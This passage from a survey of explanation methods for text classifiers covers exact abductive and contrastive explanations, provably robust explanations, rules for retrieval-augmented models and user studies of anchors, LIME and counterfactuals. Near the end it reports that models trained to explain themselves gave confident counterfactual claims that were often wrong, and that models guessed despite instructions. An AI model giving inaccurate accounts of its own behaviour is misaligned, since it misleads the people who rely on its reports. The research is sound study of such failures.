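With three or more labels, an edit can also change the model's prediction to a label other than the one in the rule. The tree has then located a decision boundary but has the wrong label on the other side. This is especially likely for a label with few examples in the neighbourhood, as "neutral" had in the restaurant reviews.

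### Exact explanations and their duality

Guidotti and colleagues remark that the anchor approach doesn't clearly extend to counterfactuals. For exact rules, there is a precise connection between the two. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, describe it for any classifier that a program can express in logic. They define two kinds of explanation for a text x and a classifier f:

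- An abductive explanation is a set of words A such that f gives every allowed version of x that keeps A the same label as x. No smaller set inside A has this property.
- A contrastive explanation is a set of words C such that changing only words in C can give a different label. No smaller set inside C has this property.

An abductive explanation is therefore an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 and no unnecessary words. If words can only be deleted, a contrastive explanation is the kind of removal set that Martens and Provost search for.

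Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element of each, and it is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. The toy text illustrates the result when deletion is the only allowed change.

| Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
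|---|---|
| {"good"} | {"good", "not"} |
| {"not", "bad"} | {"good", "bad"} |

To hit both sets on the left, we need "good" and either "not" or "bad", which gives the two sets on the right. To hit both sets on the right, we need either "good" alone or both "not" and "bad". The word "food" is in none of the sets.

Every sufficient set A shares a word with every contrastive set C. Otherwise, we could change the label by changing words in C while keeping all of A, but keeping A guarantees that the label stays the same. Conversely, any set that shares a word with every contrastive set is sufficient. The words outside it don't include a complete contrastive set, so changing them can't alter the label.

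This gives a quick way to refute a counterfactual rule. The truncated tree implies that deleting "good" changes the label, which would make {"good"} a contrastive explanation. But {"not", "bad"} is sufficient and doesn't contain "good", so the tree must be wrong. In general, changing one word can change the label only if that word is in every abductive explanation. Lam and colleagues' rules for the restaurant that "is n't a fancy place" violate this condition, which exact rules couldn't do.

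Exact rules for the same model can't contradict each other as long as they allow the same changes to the text. If we explain "food bad" using deletions only, every version is negative, so even a rule with no words is exact. That rule fails once additions are allowed, because adding "good" gives "good food bad", which is positive. To allow for additions, the explanation has to treat the absence of a word as a fact about the text. The exact reason for the negative label is that "good" and "not" are both absent, which an ordinary anchor can't express.

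The duality also covers only a change to any label other than the original, not to a particular one. For a particular label, Ignatiev and colleagues suggest a separate procedure that starts with all the features free to change. It then fixes each feature in turn at its original value if the desired label remains possible. The features left free form the explanation.

### What a program needs to compute them

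An exact explanation requires access to the model. A program translates the model into logical constraints, and a solver checks whether any allowed input keeps certain features but gets a different label. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that this is often easier in practice than in theory, since modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. For random forests, exact explanations have even been faster to compute than heuristic ones. Marques-Silva also warns that simple models need exact explanations, because the rules read off a decision tree can contain any number of redundant conditions, like the one in the full toy tree.

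Ignatiev and colleagues listed every abductive and contrastive explanation for each case in six datasets, using boosted decision trees. The average time per case ranged from 0.1 to 16.9 seconds. Across the datasets, the average length ranged from 1.9 to 7.5 features for abductive explanations and from 1.4 to 3.6 for contrastive ones. The number of explanations varied much more. In one credit dataset, a case had on average 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations, so any single rule for such a case, even if exact, is one of dozens.

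### Provably robust words for neural networks

Exact explanations are harder for neural text classifiers because their inputs are embeddings, which vary continuously. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) limits how far each word's embedding may move. For each word outside the explanation, it uses the smallest box that contains the k nearest word embeddings. A set of words is a robust explanation if the label stays the same however the other words' embeddings move within their boxes. An optimal robust explanation is one that minimizes a cost function. If the function treats every word equally, this is the shortest robust explanation.

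One of their two algorithms uses hitting sets. On the toy text, with deletions in place of boxes, it could run as follows:

1. Try the empty set. The verifier finds that "food" is negative, so the explanation must contain at least one of the deleted words "good", "not" and "bad".
2. Try "not". The verifier finds that "food not" is negative, so the explanation must also contain "good" or "bad".
3. Try "bad". The verifier finds that "food bad" is negative, so the explanation must also contain "good" or "not".
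4. Try "good", the only single word that meets all three requirements. The verifier proves that no version with "good" is negative, and the search ends.

La Malfa and colleagues also used this framework to test anchors. They generated the anchors with a language model that filled the gaps, and set k to 15 for fully connected networks and 25 for convolutional ones.

| Network | Texts | Average precision of anchors | Provably robust anchors |
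|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | Film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Almost all the anchors had at least one exception within the boxes, despite their high precision. If ten words are free and each has 15 possible replacements, there are about 1.1 trillion versions of the text. If all versions are equally likely, a precision of 0.996 still allows over four billion exceptions, and a single one makes the anchor fail the test. The box also contains points between the embeddings that don't correspond to any word, so some exceptions may not be texts that anyone could write. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that anchors aren't designed to guarantee that there are no exceptions. Their program can provide this guarantee by adding the fewest words needed to make an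 existing anchor robust.

The same program can search for a robust explanation that excludes certain words, such as the names of actors. If none exists, changing only those words within their boxes can alter the label, and La Malfa and colleagues call the decision biased. For one film review, every robust explanation of a network's decision included at least one person's name. Finding an anchor that contained a name wouldn't prove this, because another anchor might contain none.

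### The price of a guarantee

A guarantee is useful only if the explanation is shorter than the text. The whole text is always a robust explanation, and it becomes the only one if the allowed changes are large enough. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the whole text was the only robust explanation even when each embedding could move by only 0.1 in any direction. Allowing smaller changes gives shorter explanations, but the guarantee then covers fewer replacements.

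The computation can also be slow. For the tweet-like text "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", the basic hitting-set algorithm took 115 seconds. Adding a step that looks for label changes involving few words cut this to 10 seconds. A second algorithm, which looks for the largest set of words that can safely vary, took 0.4 seconds. On another short text, the improved hitting-set algorithm was faster, taking 159 seconds against 931 for the second algorithm, and the basic version reached the two-hour limit.

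These networks were tiny, with at most about 20,000 parameters. They represented each word with five numbers and read at most 100 words. By comparison, the better of the two restaurant classifiers used 768 numbers per word, and current language models have billions of parameters. The results show that exact explanations of neural text classifiers are possible, but not that anyone can compute them for the models people use now.

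### Giving up certainty for shorter rules

Probabilistic abductive explanations relax the guarantee. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) motivate them by noting that people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables at once. The local version of the problem, finding the most precise set of a limited size, is as intractable in the worst case as the search for anchors.

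Koriche and Bounia therefore use a global version, which starts from a random text instead of one fixed text. It measures how often the classifier gives that text the same label as a second random text that agrees with it on the chosen features. In the 16 toy texts, two texts agree on a word if both contain it or both lack it.

| Words on which the two texts agree | Probability of the same label |
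|---|---|
| none | 53.1% |
| "not" and "bad" | 62.5% |
| "good" | 81.3% |
| "good" and "not" | 87.5% |
| "good", "not" and "bad" | 100% |

The global figure can hide large differences between texts. Knowing whether "good" is present gives the right label for every text that contains it. But of the eight texts without it, only two are labelled positive, including "food not bad", so the same information has a precision of 25% for that text.

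In return, the global problem is much easier. Koriche and Bounia's algorithm treats the classifier as a black box and, with high probability, finds a set whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of features but steeply with the size of the explanation. In their experiments on neural networks, it found the best set more often than a greedy search did, particularly for larger sets. The guarantee assumes that features vary independently, which holds when they are deleted at random but not in natural language.

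### Exact rules for retrieved documents

A small set of documents has few enough combinations to test them all, unlike the words of a long text. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain language models that receive retrieved documents along with a question. The user specifies a property of the answer, such as being correct. Under a retention rule, the answer has that property whenever certain documents are present, regardless of which others are. Under an omission rule, the answer has it whenever certain documents are absent, again regardless of the others.

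The search starts with all the documents and removes more of them at each level. A set can be a retention rule only if every set that contains it is one too, so when a set fails, the search can skip all the sets inside it. If we treat the four words of the toy text as documents and "positive" as the property, the search tests the full text, the four three-word versions and the six two-word versions. "Food not" and "food bad" fail, which leaves "good" as the only single word worth testing. The search finds the two minimal retention rules, "good" alone and "not" with "bad", in 12 calls instead of 16. These rules are the abductive explanations.

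For the property "negative", the shortest omission rules are "good" with "not" and "good" with "bad", which match the contrastive explanations. The two don't always match, because an omission rule must hold whatever else is missing, while a contrastive explanation requires only one successful change. An omission rule is therefore a stronger claim, similar to Amgoud and Cooper's strongly valid counterfactual.

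Ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations. The search needed about 500 calls to find all retention rules, 250 for omission rules and 750 for both. Rorseth and colleagues regard ten documents as a practical limit, though users can group documents and then split the groups that matter.

The test of the rules used 50 questions that each required information from two documents, with three irrelevant documents added to each question. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In theory, the answer should be correct whenever both necessary documents are present and incorrect whenever either is missing. Nearly all the omission rules the search found were expected, but it missed many expected ones. It found nearly all the expected retention rules, along with many others.

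The models often answered correctly without the necessary documents. They sometimes guessed, probably from what they had learned in training, despite instructions not to. In other cases, a supposedly irrelevant document contained useful information. The unexpected rules may therefore accurately describe what a model does, even though they differ from what the creators of the questions intended.

Randomness is a bigger problem for calling these rules exact. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a rule that held for every combination of documents in one run may fail in the next. Suppose a model answers correctly 99% of the time for each combination that includes two particular documents out of ten. There are 256 such combinations, and the chance that the model answers correctly for all of them in one run is about 8%. Rorseth and colleagues found that taking a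 majority vote over up to ten answers barely affected their results, but they used five documents, where a rule about two of them covers only eight combinations. They suggest rules with a minimum confidence as future work, which would make the rules more like anchors.

### How much a true rule reveals

Even a correct explanation may reveal little about a classifier. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how far an explanation narrows down the classifiers that could have produced it. They start with all the classifiers that someone considers possible and keep those that give the explained case its observed output. They then remove any that don't fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step leaves a group of classifiers that is less able to fit random labels.

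Counting classifiers is a cruder measure, but it illustrates the idea on the toy text. The text has 16 versions, and a classifier could label each one positive or negative. We know that the original is positive, which leaves 2¹⁵ possible classifiers.

| What the explanation establishes | Classifiers that remain possible |
|---|---|
| nothing beyond the original label | 32,768 |
| "food bad" is negative | 16,384 |
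| "not" has a precision of exactly 75% | 5,376 |
| "food bad" is negative, and no single deletion changes the label | 1,024 |
| every version with "good" is positive | 256 |

A counterfactual text shows how the classifier labels only one other text. Günther and colleagues call this a weak counterfactual and prove that it isn't informative if the classifier could be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth. A strong counterfactual is the nearest case with another label, so it also guarantees that everything nearer keeps the original label. It is informative even for both of these large classes of classifiers. Most practical methods return weak counterfactuals because they stop at a change that alters the label without proving that no smaller change would. SEDC is an exception for linear classifiers because it finds the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, though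 this guarantee covers only deletions.

Similarly, an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for decision trees of any depth if it covers a positive share of the cases. A less precise anchor is not informative when the depth is unlimited, because it is compatible with any finite set of labels on other inputs. If the depth has a known limit, both anchors and weak counterfactuals become informative given enough data points.

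These proofs concern inputs that vary continuously. On the 16 toy texts, even the imperfect anchor "not" rules out most classifiers. But a 20-word review has over a million versions, and a counterfactual text shows the classifier's output for only one of them. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are unsuitable for audits and other high-risk uses unless the developer also guarantees that the classifier is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the case. Unlike an ordinary anchor or a single edited text, an exact rule provides the second kind of guarantee for the changes it allows.

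## What people can do with each kind of rule

Even an exact rule doesn't help a reader who misapplies it. Researchers use simulation experiments to test whether people apply rules correctly. Participants see some of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predict its labels for other inputs. These are new inputs in a forward test and edited versions of the explained input in a counterfactual test. Participants have to predict the classifier's label even if they think it is wrong. On the toy classifier, someone who knows that "good" is an anchor should predict "positive" for "good food bad" and say they don't know the label for "food bad".

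### The 2018 anchor study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors and LIME on 26 students with some training in machine learning. In two tasks, the students predicted the output of models that used tabular data. One model predicted people's incomes from census data, and the other predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. In the other two tasks, the students predicted how a model would answer questions about a picture. They made one set of predictions without explanations and another after seeing an explanation. They were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

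In the table, precision is the share of the students' predictions that were right, and "attempted" is the share of cases where they made a prediction. The LIME and anchor figures are for a single explanation on the two tabular tasks.

| Task | Precision, no explanation | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Attempted, LIME | Attempted, anchors | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
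| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Rearrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| First picture | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

With anchors, students were nearly always right and took about a third to two thirds as long per prediction as with LIME, but they attempted far fewer predictions. For 100 income cases, precision and the share attempted imply about 61 right and 28 wrong predictions with LIME, and 43 right and none wrong with anchors. Anchors mainly helped students recognise when they didn't know. On the rearrest task, students were just as precise with LIME and attempted more than twice as many cases with it, so anchors' only clear advantage there was speed.

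The samples were small. If half the students saw anchors on the rearrest task, they faced about 130 cases and attempted only 32 of them.

None of the four tasks was text classification. The anchors for the pictures were made of words, but the words came from short questions about a single image. Every anchor had one to five terms, so the study doesn't show that people can use one as long as the ten-word anchor for the restaurant that "is n't a fancy place".

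### Predicting a text classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020) made the test harder in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their participants, 32 undergraduates, predicted a neural classifier's labels for sentences from film reviews, or another network's output on census data. They had to answer every question, because allowing "I don't know" favours explanations that apply to few cases. Hase and Bansal also balanced the examples so that the classifier was wrong as often as it was right, which meant participants couldn't succeed by judging the sentiment themselves.

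Besides anchors and LIME, the study included counterfactual texts. The program sampled edited versions of a sentence and picked one with a different label and as few edits as possible. It then showed the edits one at a time, with the classifier's score after each.

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, used a task for which people have less intuition. Their 36 participants predicted whether a detector would label a text as written by a person or by ChatGPT. To give the explanations a fair chance, the researchers paired texts in the learning and test phases by how similar their explanations were.

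The table shows how participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The ratings are their own judgements of the explanations, on a scale of 1 to 7 for film reviews and 1 to 5 for detectors (averaged over three questions).

| Explanation | Film reviews, change | Film reviews, rating | Detectors, change | Detectors, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | +1.7 | 3.9 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
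| LIME | +1.0 | 4.8 | −9.7 | 3.4 |
| Counterfactual texts | −1.9 | 3.9 | not tested | not tested |
| SHAP | not tested | not tested | +2.3 | 2.9 |

The only statistically significant change in accuracy was a drop with LIME on the detectors. Neither study found that anchors helped, but the film-review results don't rule out a useful effect. In that study, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was about −8 to +11 points with anchors and −15 to +11 with counterfactual texts.

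One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows why an anchor may not help in a counterfactual test. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the label of a version that began "A teary film" and also changed two later words. This version doesn't contain "bittersweet", so the anchor doesn't apply and gives no reason to predict either label. The counterfactual text for the same sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy" and changed two other words, and participants had to guess whether "teary" would have the same effect. The correct answer was negative, and only seven of 13 responses across all the methods were right.

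The detector study may have tested weak anchors. The search often failed to finish within an hour, so Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the precision threshold to 0.75, the same value as in the restaurant comparison. They also limited the program to changing 20% of a text at a time, which makes it easier for an uninformative set of words to pass the threshold.

### Rules and counterfactuals on tables

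Delaunay compared rules, counterfactuals and linear explanations in a study of 280 people recruited online. Half of them saw a model's predictions about obesity, and the other half saw its predictions about reoffending. For each topic, 20 people saw no explanation, and 20 saw each combination of explanation type and format (text or graphics). A rule might be that a family history of obesity, an age between 23 and 26 and no physical activity lead to the prediction "obese" with 90% confidence.

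For each of four cases, participants selected the features they thought the model had used, but didn't predict its output. Delaunay compared their selections with the features in the explanation, and the two matched best with rules. On the obesity task, the median share of selected features that were in the explanation was 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with linear explanations, and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than in the control group.

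This score puts counterfactuals at a disadvantage. The obesity model had 15 features, and a counterfactual might mention only two of them. A participant who selects both, plus four others that seem medically relevant, scores 0.33 even though they understood the counterfactual. The model may well have used those four too. Delaunay accepts that participants couldn't know whether other features mattered, and suggests that "what if" questions would suit counterfactuals better.

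On the obesity task, people found more of the features in a rule when it was written as text, but graphics worked better for counterfactuals. People who saw counterfactuals or no explanation were more likely to replace their own prediction with the model's.

People did better with counterfactuals when the questions suited that kind of explanation. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had 252 people answer 12 questions about rejected loan applications. Some participants saw a single counterfactual case, such as an income of exactly $1,000. Others saw a range, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500, which is close to a counterfactual rule. Those who saw ranges answered more accurately and more confidently. The format of the explanation (numbers, sentences or graphics) affected how long participants took but not how well they understood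 it.

The ranges in that experiment came from a method that, unlike LORE, guarantees the new decision everywhere inside them, so the result supports giving people true counterfactual rules. If a rule is wrong half the time, as SS-LORE's rules were for the better restaurant classifier, the extra confidence could do harm.

### Labelling reviews with a hint

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) combined automatic measures with a user study on film reviews. They report that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity than rule-based ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a logistic regression trained to imitate the classifier agreed with it on 99% of reviews, and a decision tree trained the same way agreed on 76%. But both models imitated the classifier across the whole collection rather than near one review, and the classifier was a linear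 support vector machine, which another linear model can copy almost perfectly. The study didn't calculate fidelity for anchors or LIME, so the finding doesn't establish that word weights are more faithful than local rules, least of all for a neural network.

They measured the correctness of anchors, apparently as the share of matching reviews in the dataset that get the predicted label. Correctness averaged only 0.65 for a sample of 50 anchors, which had an average length of 1.4 words. Half of the reviews in the collection are positive and half negative, so an anchor that matched reviews at random would score about 0.5. If correctness was measured this way, these anchors told people little about other real reviews.

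In the user study, 42 people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation as a hint. Cesarini and colleagues treated a shorter response time as a sign of usefulness, and anchors did best on this measure. This is evidence that people can read a short anchor quickly, but not that the participants understood the classifier, because they never had to predict its labels. The researchers also don't report how accurate the participants' own labels were.

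### Explanations that language models write

Much of the recent work tests whether people can use a language model's explanation of its own answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, a 2023 model, would answer variations of yes-or-no questions. They made predictions after seeing only GPT-4's answer to the original question, and again after seeing its explanation as well. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

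These explanations were free text, but participants' comments also apply to rules. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the new question, which is what a rule is supposed to provide. They didn't help when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed. Some were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

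Language models don't behave like human participants, though using them instead would be cheaper. In the same study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy as the predictor by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five such predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. It trained Qwen models to explain their own behaviour and found that the new explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones. The explanations contained specific, confident counterfactual claims that were often wrong. People might be misled in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

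### What people say they prefer

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanation helps them. In the 2018 study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to do better with LIME but were more precise with anchors. On film reviews and machine-written text, participants rated LIME above anchors, even though LIME lowered their accuracy on the detectors by almost ten points.

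Hase and Bansal found no clear relationship between how highly people rated an explanation and how likely they were to predict the classifier's output correctly. Delaunay found no correlation between how well people thought they understood the model and how well they identified the features. When asked what was good and bad about their explanation, some members of Delaunay's control group seemed not to notice that they hadn't received one. Self-assessment was more informative in VanNostrand and colleagues' study, where people who felt they understood the decisions answered more questions correctly.

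Trust can also depend on whether the words in an explanation look sensible. Cesarini and colleagues asked people which of four explanations they trusted most. Of 39 valid answers, 27 were for the logistic regression, nine for the decision tree, two for LIME and one for the anchor, which had led to the fastest responses. Participants commented on whether the words related to films. By that standard, an explanation that exposed a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant word would seem less trustworthy.

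### Length, function words, negation and several rules

The claim that long anchors are hard for readers to use is largely an assumption. Anchors in the 2018 study had at most five terms. Those in the detector study could have up to ten, but the results aren't broken down by length. Experiments with other kinds of explanations suggest that people answer less accurately as the display gets larger, but they don't establish how long an anchor can be before it stops being usable.

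There is even less evidence on function words such as "was" and "but". Cesarini and colleagues removed such words before training their classifier, so their anchors couldn't contain any. The idea that a useless "but" would mislead readers is therefore still an assumption. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) offers some indirect support. Participants answered questions about information that explanations gave and information they left out. On questions about the omitted information, participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

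None of these experiments isolates the effect of negated conditions. To apply the restaurant rule that requires "n't" to be absent, a reader must infer that removing a negation should make the review positive. This looks harder than checking whether "delicious" is present. A proper test would give people equally long rules with and without negated conditions and compare their errors.

Two studies tested several explanations at once. In the 2018 study, the students attempted more predictions on both tabular tasks after seeing a second anchor. On income, the share attempted rose from 43.1% to 62.3%, but precision fell from 100% to 87.4%, slightly below the 89.9% for two LIME explanations. On rearrest, the share rose from 24.6% to 45.4% and precision stayed high at 95.8%, though each prediction took about five seconds longer. The two anchors explained different predictions, whereas SS-LORE gives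 a decision rule and one or more counterfactual rules for the same review. Hase and Bansal came closer to this combination by showing an anchor, LIME weights, a counterfactual text and a similar training example together. Accuracy on film reviews rose by 3.8 points, with a margin of error of 11 points.
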